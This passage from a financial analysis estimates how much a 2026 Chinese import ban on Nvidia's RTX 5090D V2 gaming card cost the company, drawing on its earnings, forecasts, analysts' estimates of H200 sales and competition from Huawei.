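The low case assumes modest demand for an expensive card. It could also describe stronger demand with some sales continuing despite the ban, since Mujtaba reported in June that Colorful was still making and selling the card. The high case is close to the bottom of The Next Web's range and is higher than the volume figures support. Even so, it costs Nvidia only about 1% of quarterly earnings.

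All three cases describe a full quarter. The ban covered 73 of the 91 days in the quarter to July 26, so the illustrative case gives a loss of about $400 million for that quarter if sales were spread evenly. The last quarter of fiscal 2027 has 14 weeks instead of 13. From May 15 to the end of fiscal 2027, the illustrative case gives about $1.4 billion in lost sales and, at a 60% margin, 3 cents a share in lost earnings.

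### Chips and memory that Nvidia can use elsewhere

So far the calculation counts every unsold card as lost revenue, which is right only if Nvidia had chips to spare. If it was selling everything it could make, it could use processors that did not go to China in other products.

The RTX 5090D V2 has as many processing cores as the global RTX 5090, which suggests that both use the same chip. The RTX 5090 was also scarce. The Next Web noted in May that it had reached $5,300 on the Korean grey market. By September the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, compared with a launch price of $1,999, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026).

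The two cards had similar official prices before tax, at $1,999 in the United States and $2,031 in China. At those prices, Nvidia would lose little by moving a processor from one card to the other. Sellers further down the supply chain keep much of the difference between $1,999 and $5,000, unless Nvidia raises what it charges card makers.

Memory, more than processors, may limit how many RTX 5090s Nvidia can build in place of the banned card. Four banned 24 GB cards use as much memory as three 32 GB RTX 5090s, so if memory is the scarce part, Nvidia recovers about 75% of the lost revenue.

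Workstation cards offer a more profitable use. In October 2026, *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that US rules let Nvidia sell to China. The $35bn total works out to about $11,700 a card. Nvidia expected to fill perhaps 5% to 10% of the orders because it could not make enough cards.

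The following month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* put the share at 1% of a larger total. Customers who expect to receive only part of their orders have a reason to order too much, so neither order figure reliably measures demand. According to both reports, supply was limiting Nvidia's sales in China by the autumn.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production*, Nvidia reportedly stopped making its global flagship in October to shift chips from gaming to data-center and professional products. If that is right, it would probably have cut production of the Chinese version even without the ban, and the ban's cost in the last months of 2026 could be close to zero.

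The argument is weaker for May and June. Nvidia's filing describes long manufacturing lead times, and Nvidia could not reassign any processors it had already permanently configured for the Chinese card. The firmware lock that Peddie described is software, so Nvidia could in principle reverse it, but it is unclear whether Nvidia could also restore the full memory connection. Nvidia's early losses were therefore probably closer to the gross estimate than its later losses were.

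### Buyers who choose another Nvidia card

Some gamers who could not buy the banned card will have bought an RTX 5080, the closest in speed of the new gaming cards on legal sale in China. It is still a good deal slower. The banned card is nearly as fast as the RTX 5090 in games, and Asia Times cited reports that the RTX 5090 is 30% to 68% faster than the RTX 5080.

Each buyer who switches from the flagship to the RTX 5080 brings Nvidia roughly half the revenue. A price leak that TechPowerUp reported before launch listed the RTX 5080 at 9,999 yuan and the flagship at 18,999 yuan. The leaked flagship price was too high, so only the ratio between the two prices is of much use here.

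A worked example shows how switching and redirected supply combine. Suppose that Nvidia fails to sell 100 of the banned cards, that memory is the scarce part, and that half the buyers take an RTX 5080 instead:

- The 100 banned cards would have used 2,400 GB of memory and earned Nvidia about $140,000.
- Fifty RTX 5080s use 800 GB and earn about $35,000.
- The remaining 1,600 GB is enough for 50 RTX 5090s, sold outside China, which earn about $70,000.

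Nvidia recovers $105,000, or 75% of what it lost. At that rate, the illustrative loss of $500 million a quarter falls to $125 million, or about a quarter of a cent a share at a 60% margin. The example assumes that Nvidia can reuse the processors and that half the buyers switch. If it can reuse none and nobody switches, the loss remains $500 million.

AI developers, who need more memory than the RTX 5080 has, may instead wait for a workstation card, rent computing power, buy a Chinese chip or turn to the black market. Nvidia earns nothing from a customer who moves to Huawei, and that customer may not come back.

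The black market was well established before the ban. Reporters for Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) travelled through Asia and met both middlemen who connect buyers with suppliers and repairers who salvage parts from dead cards. In 2026 a third-party shop on JD.com briefly offered the full RTX 5090 for 35,999 yuan, more than twice the official price of the banned card, according to Digital Citizen's *Banned RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 listings appear on JD*. Peddie gives the RTX 5090's price as 91,999 yuan, but Digital Citizen lists that price for a 96 GB server card.

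Nvidia receives its normal price for a smuggled RTX 5090, because it sold the processor to a card maker before anyone smuggled the finished card. Smugglers and resellers keep the markup. Mujtaba reported that black-market prices for some Blackwell products had roughly doubled by late June, but the increase did not directly add to Nvidia's revenue.

Smuggling also makes up for lost sales only if Nvidia can make more cards. If the RTX 5090 is sold out, each card smuggled to Shenzhen is one that a buyer in another country would have bought, so Nvidia's total sales stay the same. Smugglers could also get the RTX 5090D V2 itself past customs. Mujtaba suggested in May that dealers would smuggle leftover cards to other countries or sell them directly to AI companies.

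### Stock that Nvidia cannot sell

Of these factors, only unsold stock makes the loss larger, because Nvidia might have to write it off, as it did with the H20.

The size of this loss depends on where the stock was on May 15. Cards already in mainland shops had cleared customs, and retailers could presumably go on selling them. Nvidia stores a substantial portion of its products in Hong Kong and distributes them from there, according to its filing. Hong Kong runs its own customs service, so processors in those warehouses would still have had to clear mainland customs.

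The cards may still have had some value. At least one shop outside the mainland, in Hong Kong, listed the card at launch, although Peddie wrote that it has no legal sales channel outside China. Wccftech's *RTX 5090 D V2 Will Reportedly Cost $830 Less* described how card makers sold off their remaining stock in 2025 after US rules ended shipments of the RTX 5090D, another card meant only for China. Some of that stock turned up at retailers abroad.

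Card makers bear part of the risk, because Nvidia has already been paid, or is owed payment, for processors it has delivered to companies like Colorful. Nvidia might still compensate them. It mentions pricing programs for its sales partners in its filing, and at the end of April it had $4.2 billion set aside for customer programs of all kinds.

At a price of $1,400 and a 60% gross margin, each processor cost $560 to make. If Nvidia was left with 100,000 that it could not use, the write-off would be $56 million, or about 0.2 cents a share after tax. Nvidia recorded $1.1 billion of provisions for excess stock and purchase commitments in the quarter before the ban, when nothing unusual had happened, so a write-off of this size would be hard to notice.

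## What Nvidia reported and forecast on May 20

Nvidia's results covered a quarter that ended before the ban, so only the forecast for the next quarter could reflect it. Nvidia forecast revenue of $91.0 billion and did not mention the card in its results release, its quarterly filing or its call with analysts.

The forecast included a sentence about China that covered only AI processors for data centers there. Nvidia had begun leaving these out of its forecasts long before the ban. Several news outlets mistakenly took the sentence to cover all of Nvidia's business in China.

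### Results and forecast against expectations

Revenue was $81.6 billion, up 85% from a year earlier, or 107% if the $4.6 billion of H20 sales to China is excluded from the year-earlier quarter. On Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Ben Reitzes of Melius Research put data-center growth outside China at about 120%, close to the result of making the same adjustment to data-center revenue.

Non-GAAP earnings were $1.87 a share. Under standard accounting rules they were $2.39, mainly because Nvidia gained $15.9 billion on its investments in other companies. Gains and losses on these investments can obscure the effect of lost gaming card sales on the standard figure. Nvidia estimated in its filing that a 10% fall in the listed shares it owns would reduce their value by $3.9 billion. That would lower earnings by about 13 cents a share after tax, while losing $500 million of card sales would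 lower them by roughly one cent.

Starting with this quarter, Nvidia's non-GAAP earnings subtract the cost of shares given to employees, which they used to leave out. The previous quarter's earnings were $1.62 a share on the old definition, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported, and $1.59 on the new one. Comparing this quarter's $1.87 with the old $1.62 therefore understates the increase by three cents a share, which is more than the ban was likely to cost in a full quarter.

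Nvidia beat the consensus forecast, which varies slightly between data companies. Reuters' *Nvidia forecasts revenue above estimates, announces $80 billion share buyback* (2026) used averages from the financial data company LSEG. Quartz (2026) used Bloomberg's revenue average of $79.2 billion, almost the same as the figure Farhath cited before the release. Capital Brief gave an average of $87.4 billion for the following quarter, higher than LSEG's.

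| | Nvidia | Lowest consensus | Highest consensus | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quarter to April 26 | $81.62 billion | $78.86 billion | $79.23 billion | $0.37 billion |
| Non-GAAP earnings per share | $1.87 | $1.76 | $1.78 | 2 cents |
| Revenue forecast, quarter to July 26 | $91.0 billion | $86.84 billion | $87.4 billion | $0.56 billion |

The card probably brought in $100 million to $500 million a quarter. Losing all of it would reduce Nvidia's revenue by about as much as the difference between two data companies' averages of analysts' forecasts. Individual analysts' forecasts differed by far more. The highest for the quarter to July was $96.2 billion, according to Capital Brief. Nvidia's own forecast was $5.2 billion lower, but still well above the average.

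### Too coarse to show one card

Nvidia's $91.0 billion forecast had a margin of plus or minus 2%, or about $1.8 billion. The quarter began before the ban, and the estimated loss from the ban in that quarter is $80 million to $400 million, at most about 22% of the margin.

Nvidia's forecasts can be far off. In February, it forecast revenue of $78.0 billion for the quarter to April, also plus or minus 2%. It reported $3.6 billion more, nine times the largest likely loss from the ban in the following quarter.

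Rounding could also have hidden the loss. Nvidia's forecasts of $45.0 billion in May 2025, $78.0 billion in February 2026 and $91.0 billion in May 2026 were all in whole billions. If the company rounds to the nearest billion, subtracting $400 million might not have changed the published figure.

The forecast gross margin of 75.0%, plus or minus half a percentage point, is no more revealing. Suppose Nvidia would have sold another $400 million of these cards at a 60% margin:

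- With the ban, revenue is $91.0 billion and gross profit is $68.25 billion, or 75.00%.
- Without the ban, revenue is $91.4 billion and gross profit is $68.49 billion, or 74.93%.

The ban slightly raises the margin because the card probably earns less per dollar of sales than Nvidia's data-center products. Writing off $56 million of unsold processors, the example used earlier, would lower the margin by about 0.06 percentage points and almost cancel the increase.

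### The sentence about China

In the results release, Nvidia wrote that it "is not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China in its outlook." This exclusion does not cover gaming cards, which belong to Edge Computing, or networking equipment, which is not compute. Nvidia did not publish its assumptions about gaming sales in China, so this statement is not a forecast of the ban's effect.

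Nvidia probably records most sales of these cards as gaming revenue, because it sells the processor to card makers and often cannot know where the finished card ends up. It may count a few as Data Center revenue if it knows that customers installed them in data centers.

Kress said on the call that Nvidia was excluding this revenue because it was still "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country" under its H200 licences. That reason applied before the ban. She called the exclusion "consistent with last quarter", and 24/7 Wall St.'s summary of the February forecast confirms that it also excluded this revenue.

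Nvidia treated Chinese data-center sales the same way in its February and May forecasts, so the two are comparable. The May forecast was $13 billion higher. Analysts seem to have treated those sales the same way. Will Rhind, who runs the fund company GraniteShares, said before the release that the consensus "currently assumes zero China revenue". He was discussing the H200, according to Kiplinger's *Nvidia Earnings* (2026), so he presumably meant revenue from AI chips.

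Some coverage made the exclusion sound much broader. Kiplinger's live blog first reported that Nvidia expected no "data center revenue" from China, omitting the word "compute", and later that it was not seeing "any revenue from China". The headline of Zafar's Wccftech article, *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*, made a similar claim. A video caption in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* described a forecast with "no contributions from China".

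Taken literally, these versions are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because Nvidia gave no sign that it expected the $4.55 billion a quarter from China-headquartered customers to fall to zero. If the forecast had excluded all Chinese revenue, it would already have left out the RTX 5090D V2, and the ban could not have reduced actual sales below what Nvidia had assumed.

### What Nvidia said about gaming, and what it left out

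Kress said consumer demand "fell modestly due to higher memory and system prices" in the quarter to April, before the ban. Any later weakness in gaming sales could have the same cause, so it would not by itself be evidence of what the ban cost Nvidia.

She expected the next quarter's growth to come mainly from data centers and gave no separate forecast for Edge Computing, so investors had no official figure for gaming sales to compare with the later results. Edge Computing revenue had also just risen by $556 million in one quarter, so its normal quarterly changes are as large as the ban's likely effect.

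Nvidia made the ban's effect on revenue harder to trace by changing its reporting categories on May 20. It had previously reported gaming revenue separately, but now combined it with revenue from workstations, cars and other products in a category called Edge Computing. When Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley asked why, Huang said he wanted investors to understand the business better. No evidence connects the change to the ban. Nvidia had recalculated nine quarters of revenue under the new categories, and it probably began that work before May 15.

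None of the eight analysts who asked questions on the call asked about the card, although the Financial Times story was already public. They asked about growth, the new categories, central processors and Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of data-center products. Only Reitzes mentioned China, when he excluded it from his growth figure.

Nvidia also did not disclose the ban in its quarterly filing. It stated there that it could still ship gaming processors to China as of April 26, but by the time it published the filing, customs had reportedly been blocking one of them for five days. The filing includes other events from after the quarter, such as a board decision on May 18, so Nvidia could have added the customs listing if it had considered it important and certain enough.

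In the section on risks, Nvidia warned that the US government might extend its export controls to more gaming cards and that Chinese limits on gaming time could reduce Edge Computing revenue. It also described Chinese pressure on customers not to buy or import its data-center products, including those designed for China. It warned generally that further restrictions could hurt its results, but it did not report that Beijing had blocked a gaming card.

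Nvidia disclosed that China's competition regulator had reached a preliminary finding in September 2025 that the company discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them degraded products to comply with US rules. The regulator considered this a breach of the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Nvidia warned that it could face financial penalties or restrictions on its networking business. The finding gives some support to the card makers' guess that officials disliked deliberately weakened products, but the filing does not connect the finding with the customs listing.

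Nvidia told investors in 2025 how much the H20 restriction had reduced its next forecast, but it gave no such figure for the gaming card. That omission is weak evidence that it expected a small loss. If the card had brought in 3% of revenue, the top of The Next Web's range, the ban would have cost about $2.0 billion in the quarter to July. That is more than the forecast's 2% margin, and Nvidia would probably have explained a loss of that size.

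Nvidia may have been silent for other reasons, though. The forecast came only five days after the listing, and the customs administration had published no notice. The company may have been unsure whether the ban would last, or may not have revised its forecast. Its silence makes a loss of billions less likely, but does not help distinguish a loss of $100 million from one of $500 million.

### Huang's remarks about Huawei

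After the results, Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China's AI chip market to Huawei. OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei* quotes him as saying that Chinese demand was "quite large" and that local chip companies were doing well "because we've evacuated that market".

eWeek's *Jensen Huang* also reported his advice that investors should expect nothing. Without its context, the remark could seem to cover every product Nvidia sells in China. According to CNBC's text, as reposted by the Brazilian site Ubiratã Online, he was talking about approvals to sell advanced chips in the country. The RTX 5090D V2 needed no US licence. Huang's advice matches the forecast's assumption about data-center chips and adds nothing about gaming cards.

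Two days before the results, Huang had sounded more hopeful, telling Bloomberg TV that his "sense is that, over time, the market will open", according to Kiplinger. News of the ban broke between the two interviews, but his remarks don't show that it changed his mind, because the first was about the long run and the second about the near future. He also told CNBC that Nvidia would be "delighted" to serve the Chinese market, as Zafar reported, so he had not given up on returning.

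Huang's statements are best read partly as lobbying. He told Fox Business that China had "all the chips they need" and that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". This seems to conflict with his statement to CNBC that Chinese demand was large, although on Fox he was talking mainly about China's national security needs. Both statements support his argument that US restrictions have helped Huawei. By saying "evacuated", he also leaves out Beijing's role in blocking the H200.

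### The buyback and the dividend

Nvidia also announced that its board had added $80.0 billion to its share buyback authorization, which had $38.5 billion left at the end of April. The company raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share, payable on June 26 to those who owned shares on June 4.

The filing dates both decisions to May 18, three days after customs listed the card and shortly before the Financial Times reported it. The board could have known about the ban by then, but there is no evidence that it was responding to the ban. Kress said on the call that Nvidia had already announced at GTC, its developer conference, that it planned to return about half of its free cash flow this year. Free cash flow is the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment.

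The amounts fit that plan. Free cash flow in the quarter to April was $48.6 billion, half of which is about $24 billion. The new dividend costs about $6 billion a quarter on 24.2 billion shares. That leaves about $18 billion for buybacks, slightly less than Nvidia spent on them in the quarter before the ban. At that rate, the combined $118.5 billion would last about six and a half quarters.

Some investors, including John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, had wanted Nvidia to change how it used its cash. Belton said before the results that returning half of it could make a real difference to the shares. The sums are also far too large for the ban to explain. Losing $500 million of card sales a quarter at a 60% margin would cost Nvidia about $250 million after tax, or 4% of the new dividend.

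## How analysts and investors valued the Chinese market

Analysts who followed Nvidia wrote almost nothing about the banned card in the weeks around May 20, 2026. They instead estimated the H200 sales Nvidia might make if Beijing allowed the chip in, and the size of the whole Chinese market for AI chips. Most of those estimates fall between $14 billion and $50 billion a year, while the card probably brought in $0.4 billion to $2 billion. Using a figure in that higher range as the cost of the ban would overstate the cost at least sevenfold.

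### What analysts discussed after the results

Before the results, the investment research firm Morningstar predicted "some sort of update regarding sales in China" in *Ahead of Earnings, Is Nvidia Stock a Buy* and counted US export restrictions among the risks. Afterwards it raised its estimate of a share's value from $260 to $280 and mentioned neither China nor the card. Patience (2026), in *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027*, mentioned China only because Nvidia had excluded data-center sales there from its forecast.

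Wealth Professional's *Nvidia revenue jumps but shares slide for third time after earnings* reported the ban, but the analysts it quoted had other concerns. Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha, which compiles analysts' forecasts, expected revenue growth to slow to about 36% in the next fiscal year. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, thought Nvidia was becoming a safe, mature investment like Apple.

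The analysts' priorities make sense given the amounts. Morningstar expected Nvidia's data-center business to bring in $333 billion in fiscal 2027. Raising a growth forecast on that base by one percentage point, from 36% to 37%, adds $3.3 billion in annual revenue, which is more than the card's entire sales.

Analysts on Nvidia's May 20 call asked about similar topics, including growth, the new reporting categories and Rubin. They also asked about a specialized processor for fast responses, Nvidia's share of inference work, and central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside graphics processors. Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs gave Huang the best opening to bring up China when he asked what could lift revenue above the $1 trillion Nvidia expected from Blackwell and Rubin products through 2027. Huang named a larger share of the leading AI developers' computing, then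 CPUs, then the specialized processor.

None of the eight analysts who spoke on the earnings call asked about China. This is weak evidence that they didn't care, because analysts get few questions on these calls and Kress had already covered the H200 in her opening remarks. Still, three of them asked about CPUs, which Nvidia expected to bring in nearly $20 billion that year, about as much as some analysts thought H200 sales to China could. Nvidia was counting on the CPU revenue but had put no revenue from AI chip sales to China in its forecast.

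According to The Next Web, Nvidia described its China business as "small but material" in its prepared remarks. Kress did not use the phrase on the call, so it is not good evidence of how the company judged the ban.

### Estimates of H200 sales

Analysts had been estimating possible H200 sales since late 2025. *This China Wildcard Could Supercharge Nvidia* (Jain, 2026) reported an estimate by Harlan Sur of JPMorgan that every 100,000 H200s shipped to China would bring in about $3 billion. That is about $30,000 a chip, slightly more than the $27,000 Reuters reported.

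The other estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions:

- UBS expected $5 billion to $10 billion a quarter if Washington allowed exports, according to AllMind AI, a site that summarizes market news. Washington was still considering the question at the time.
- TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) put demand at $40 billion to $50 billion if Nvidia could make as many chips as customers wanted.
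- Aaron Rakers of Wells Fargo estimated in March 2026 that China could add more than $25 billion a year, according to iTiger's *NVIDIA CEO Confirms Return of Chinese Orders*. Huang had just confirmed that Chinese purchase orders were arriving.
- Asia Times reported in May 2026 that unnamed analysts put the H200's potential at more than $14 billion a year.

Dividing each by Sur's $30,000 makes them easier to compare:

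| Estimate | Amount | Period | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, late 2025 | $5–10 billion | Quarter | 170,000–330,000 |
| TechInsights, December 2025 | $40–50 billion | Not stated | 1.3–1.7 million |
| Wells Fargo, March 2026 | Over $25 billion | Year | Over 830,000 |
| Analysts in Asia Times, May 2026 | Over $14 billion | Year | Over 470,000 |

US rules made Rakers's estimate, the highest of these, unreachable. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American policy research group, estimated that the January export rule could permit up to one million chips, but the licences that Washington had reportedly granted by May covered only about 750,000. Rakers's estimate would have required Nvidia to sell more chips than all the licensed buyers together were allowed to purchase.

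Asia Times gave no price or quantity with the $14 billion figure, and no earlier source for it has turned up. The figure is close to what Nvidia would keep from selling its inventory of H200s, which Tech Newsday's *Chinese customs blocks Nvidia's H200 imports, sources say* put at roughly 700,000 in January. At $27,000 each, those chips would sell for $18.9 billion, or $14.2 billion after the 25% US fee. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the figure represents a one-time sale of existing inventory rather than yearly income.

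By then, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, worth about $54 billion. Nvidia did not have enough in stock to fill those orders, and filling them would have violated US rules.

Rakers also estimated the effect on earnings, at more than 60 cents a share, which makes it possible to work out the profit margin he assumed:

1. Sixty cents on 24.39 billion shares is $14.6 billion of after-tax profit.
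2. At a 17% tax rate, that requires $17.6 billion before tax.
3. On $25 billion of sales, the margin is about 70%.

That is close to Nvidia's normal 75% gross margin, so he seems to have assumed that customers would pay most of the US fee. If Nvidia paid the full 25% itself, the same sales would add about 39 cents a share. TechInsights thought Nvidia might be able to charge enough to cover the fee, because Chinese buyers would be competing with its other customers for scarce chips.

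### What the $50 billion market measures

Huang described China as a $50 billion opportunity in August 2025, Fortune reported. In May 2026, the Miami Herald gave the same figure as his estimate of what China's AI business might be worth "this year".

UBS also valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion in 2025, but thought local suppliers already met about 20% of demand. That left about $40 billion for all foreign companies, including Nvidia's rival AMD, which already had US licences for one of its chips. Bernstein Research estimated the market at $37 billion for 2025 and $69 billion for 2027, according to Aigazine.

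The H20 is a better guide than the size of the market to what Nvidia loses by being shut out of China. Before the US restriction, the chip was on course to earn about $28 billion a year. Huang also had a reason to quote a large figure for the market, because he was lobbying for looser export controls.

In December 2025, TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reported Bernstein's forecast that Nvidia's share would fall from about 54% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei taking roughly half the market. If the market grew steadily between Bernstein's two figures, it would be worth about $50 billion in 2026, and Nvidia's 8% would be $4 billion. Three months later, Rakers estimated more than $25 billion, but that was what Nvidia could earn if China opened up, not a forecast like Bernstein's.

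The $4 billion is approximate, because Bernstein's numbers don't fit together well. Aigazine puts Huawei's projected 2026 revenue from these chips at about $12 billion. If that were half the market, the whole market would be worth only about $24 billion. Bernstein may have calculated the shares from the number of chips or computing power instead of dollars.

### Forecasts with no Chinese AI chips in them

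Many investors thought Nvidia had nothing left to lose in China. TIKR's *NVIDIA Stock Rose This Week as Jensen Huang Joins Trump in Beijing*, published just before the results, asserted that "every analyst model currently assumes zero China data center revenue", so any reopening would be "pure upside". The Miami Herald described China as "less about survival and more about upside".

"Every" is probably too strong, since AllMind AI wrote that analysts had "largely" not included H200 sales. But the general point is well supported. Huang announced in 2025 that Nvidia would stop counting China in its forecasts, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly to Exclude China from Forecasts as H20 Ban Persists*.

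Reitzes's figure of about 120% for data-center growth outside China gives this view its best numerical support. Removing H20 sales from the year-earlier quarter gives nearly the same result:

- Data Center revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was $75.2 billion.
- A year earlier it was $39.1 billion, including $4.6 billion of H20 sales. Without them it was $34.5 billion.
- $75.2 billion ÷ $34.5 billion = 2.18, so revenue grew 118%.

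Growth without the adjustment was 92%. The rest of the business added $40.7 billion in quarterly sales, about nine times the lost H20 sales.

The adjustment is incomplete because it removes H20 sales but not sales of networking equipment and other products to Chinese customers. Some of the chips behind the growth "outside China" may also have ended up in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China despite the export controls. Nvidia would have recorded those sales under the first buyer's country.

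None of this applies directly to the banned card, because the exclusion did not cover gaming cards. Including the H200 in every forecast would not change the loss, which is small because the card's sales were small.

A second argument for a negligible loss is that Nvidia could sell its chips elsewhere. Huang said on the call that he expected supply to limit sales of Vera Rubin, its next generation of AI systems, for as long as Nvidia sells it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who opposes selling more chips to China, told Reuters that such sales would mean "fewer Nvidia chips for U.S. firms". If he is right, Nvidia loses little revenue when China refuses a chip, because an American company buys one instead.

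The argument is weaker for H200s that Nvidia had already made. According to Webull, the company still had around 500,000 in stock in August, worth $13.5 billion at $27,000 each. This suggests that Nvidia could not have sold all its H200s elsewhere at full price, although there was demand for older chips outside China. Kress reported that the cost of renting an H100, a chip from the same generation, had risen 20% since the start of the year.

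### The ban as a signal about the H200

The Next Web thought the card's sales mattered less than what the ban showed about Beijing. It described the ban as China's first visible enforcement step after the Trump-Xi summit. If Chinese officials would not allow imports of even a weakened gaming card, they seemed unlikely to allow a far more powerful AI chip.

An analyst can value Nvidia's potential sales in China by multiplying them by the profit margin and by the probability that they happen. The example below uses the $14 billion figure from Asia Times, a 50% margin (Nvidia's 75% gross margin less the full US fee), and invented probabilities.

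| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Possible H200 sales per year | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| Profit margin | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that sales begin | 30% | 20% |
| Expected profit per year | $2.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

In this example, the ban costs $700 million a year in expected profit, or about 2.4 cents a share after tax. With Wells Fargo's figure of $25 billion, the cost would be about 4.3 cents a share.

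The card probably earned Nvidia $480 million to $840 million a year before tax, assuming quarterly sales of $200 million to $350 million and a 60% margin. A fall of 7 to 12 percentage points in the probability of H200 sales would therefore cost investors about as much as losing the card's sales. The Next Web could be right that the signal mattered more than those lost sales, but only if the ban greatly lowered investors' expectations of H200 sales.

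Even then, the effect on the value of a share would be small. Morningstar's $260 estimate was 33 times the earnings it expected in fiscal 2027. Applying the same multiple to 2.4 cents gives about 80 cents a share, or 0.3% of the estimate. That overstates the effect, because a multiple of 33 is appropriate for profits expected to grow and last for many years, and the H200 was already an old chip.

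The ban also removed less expected profit because Beijing had been keeping the H200 out since January, which had already made sales in China unlikely. An investor who saw only a 5% chance of those sales before the ban had $350 million of expected annual profit to lose.

Beijing's decisions over the following months suggest that the ban was a poor guide to its plans for the H200. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that in early July Beijing was considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy 200,000 of the chips. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) thought officials wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" at Chinese AI companies while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials with those aims could well ban a gaming card and allow the H200 in the same year, because the H200 is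 much more useful for training large models.

The sales that followed were small, though. Two hundred thousand H200s would have brought in about $5.4 billion, well short of $14 billion. Few of the chips seem to have reached mainland China. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quoted Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, telling Congress on July 14 that exports so far had been "minimal".

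ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200 chips in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong was one option, but it had little spare data-center space or power. Matt Bryson of the investment firm Wedbush expected only a "minimal" boost to Nvidia's China revenue. A week later, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia still forecast no data-center revenue from China.

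On November 17, Kress, then acting chief executive, announced that Nvidia would stop selling the H200 in China. The United States had issued new export rules the day before, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). An investor who concluded from the May ban that H200 sales in China would stay small was therefore right, but partly because of US decisions that could not have been predicted from the ban.

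### Developers who move to Chinese chips

A longer-term worry is that Chinese developers will switch permanently to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Castellano (2026) argued in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* that US restrictions were strengthening Huawei and Cambricon and threatening Nvidia's strongest competitive advantage. James had argued in August that the H200 was arriving too late because domestic chips had already taken over the market.

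The worry is largely about software, because developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's hardware. A company that moves to Huawei has to adapt its code and retrain its engineers, and Morningstar counts these switching costs among Nvidia's main protections against competitors. Once a company has moved, the work needed to switch back protects Huawei instead.

The banned card may matter more than its sales suggest, because hobbyists and small labs learn CUDA on Nvidia gaming cards, and some of these people later choose chips for larger companies. Nobody has measured this effect, and the RTX 5080, which also runs CUDA, stayed on sale.

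The timing makes it hard to blame the ban for much of the shift. Nvidia had about 95% of China's AI chip market before US export controls. By 2025 it had 55% and Chinese makers had 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Five months before customs listed the card, Bernstein was already predicting that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% and that Chinese companies would reach about 80%, as KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* reported. Castellano blames Washington's export controls, so his $70 billion cannot be a cost of a Chinese import ban. That figure is also about as large as the entire Chinese market that Bernstein forecast for 2027.

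Chinese companies also kept trying to buy from Nvidia. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, took Beijing's change of mind in July as evidence that Chinese companies still depended on Nvidia's software. The large orders that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly placed for Nvidia workstation cards in the autumn also suggest this. However, Cao reported in the South China Morning Post that some analysts expected Chinese companies to use H200s to supplement domestic chips, not replace them, and didn't see the H200 as a direct threat to Huawei or Moore Threads. If so, strong demand for Nvidia's chips doesn't show that customers are staying loyal to it.

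Nvidia's eventual loss depends partly on how many chips China can make, and forecasters disagree about that. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cited a forecast that Huawei's AI chip sales would grow by at least 60% in 2026. Bernstein expected Chinese production to reach $91 billion by 2028, slightly more than the country's total demand of $88 billion.

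The research group Epoch AI was much more pessimistic about Huawei. It identified high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as the main bottleneck. It estimated that if Huawei can use only Chinese-made memory, the total computing power of the chips it produces could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, the figure would reach only about 11%.

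Both forecasts could be right, because Bernstein measured sales in dollars and Epoch AI measured computing power. Chinese companies with no alternative may pay high prices for weaker chips. In that case, Nvidia could be shut out of China for years, but Huawei would have few chips left to compete with it abroad.

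## What the share price shows

Nvidia's shares fell 0.8% on May 19, 2026, the day some accounts say the Financial Times report came out, and 1.8% on May 21, the first trading day after Nvidia's results. Neither fall measures what the ban cost, because the first may well have happened before the report came out and the second followed a full set of results and a new forecast. Even on generous assumptions, losing the card's profit should lower the share price by about 0.6% at most, which is below the average daily move of 2.2% in the weeks before the ban.

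### Prices from May 14 to May 22

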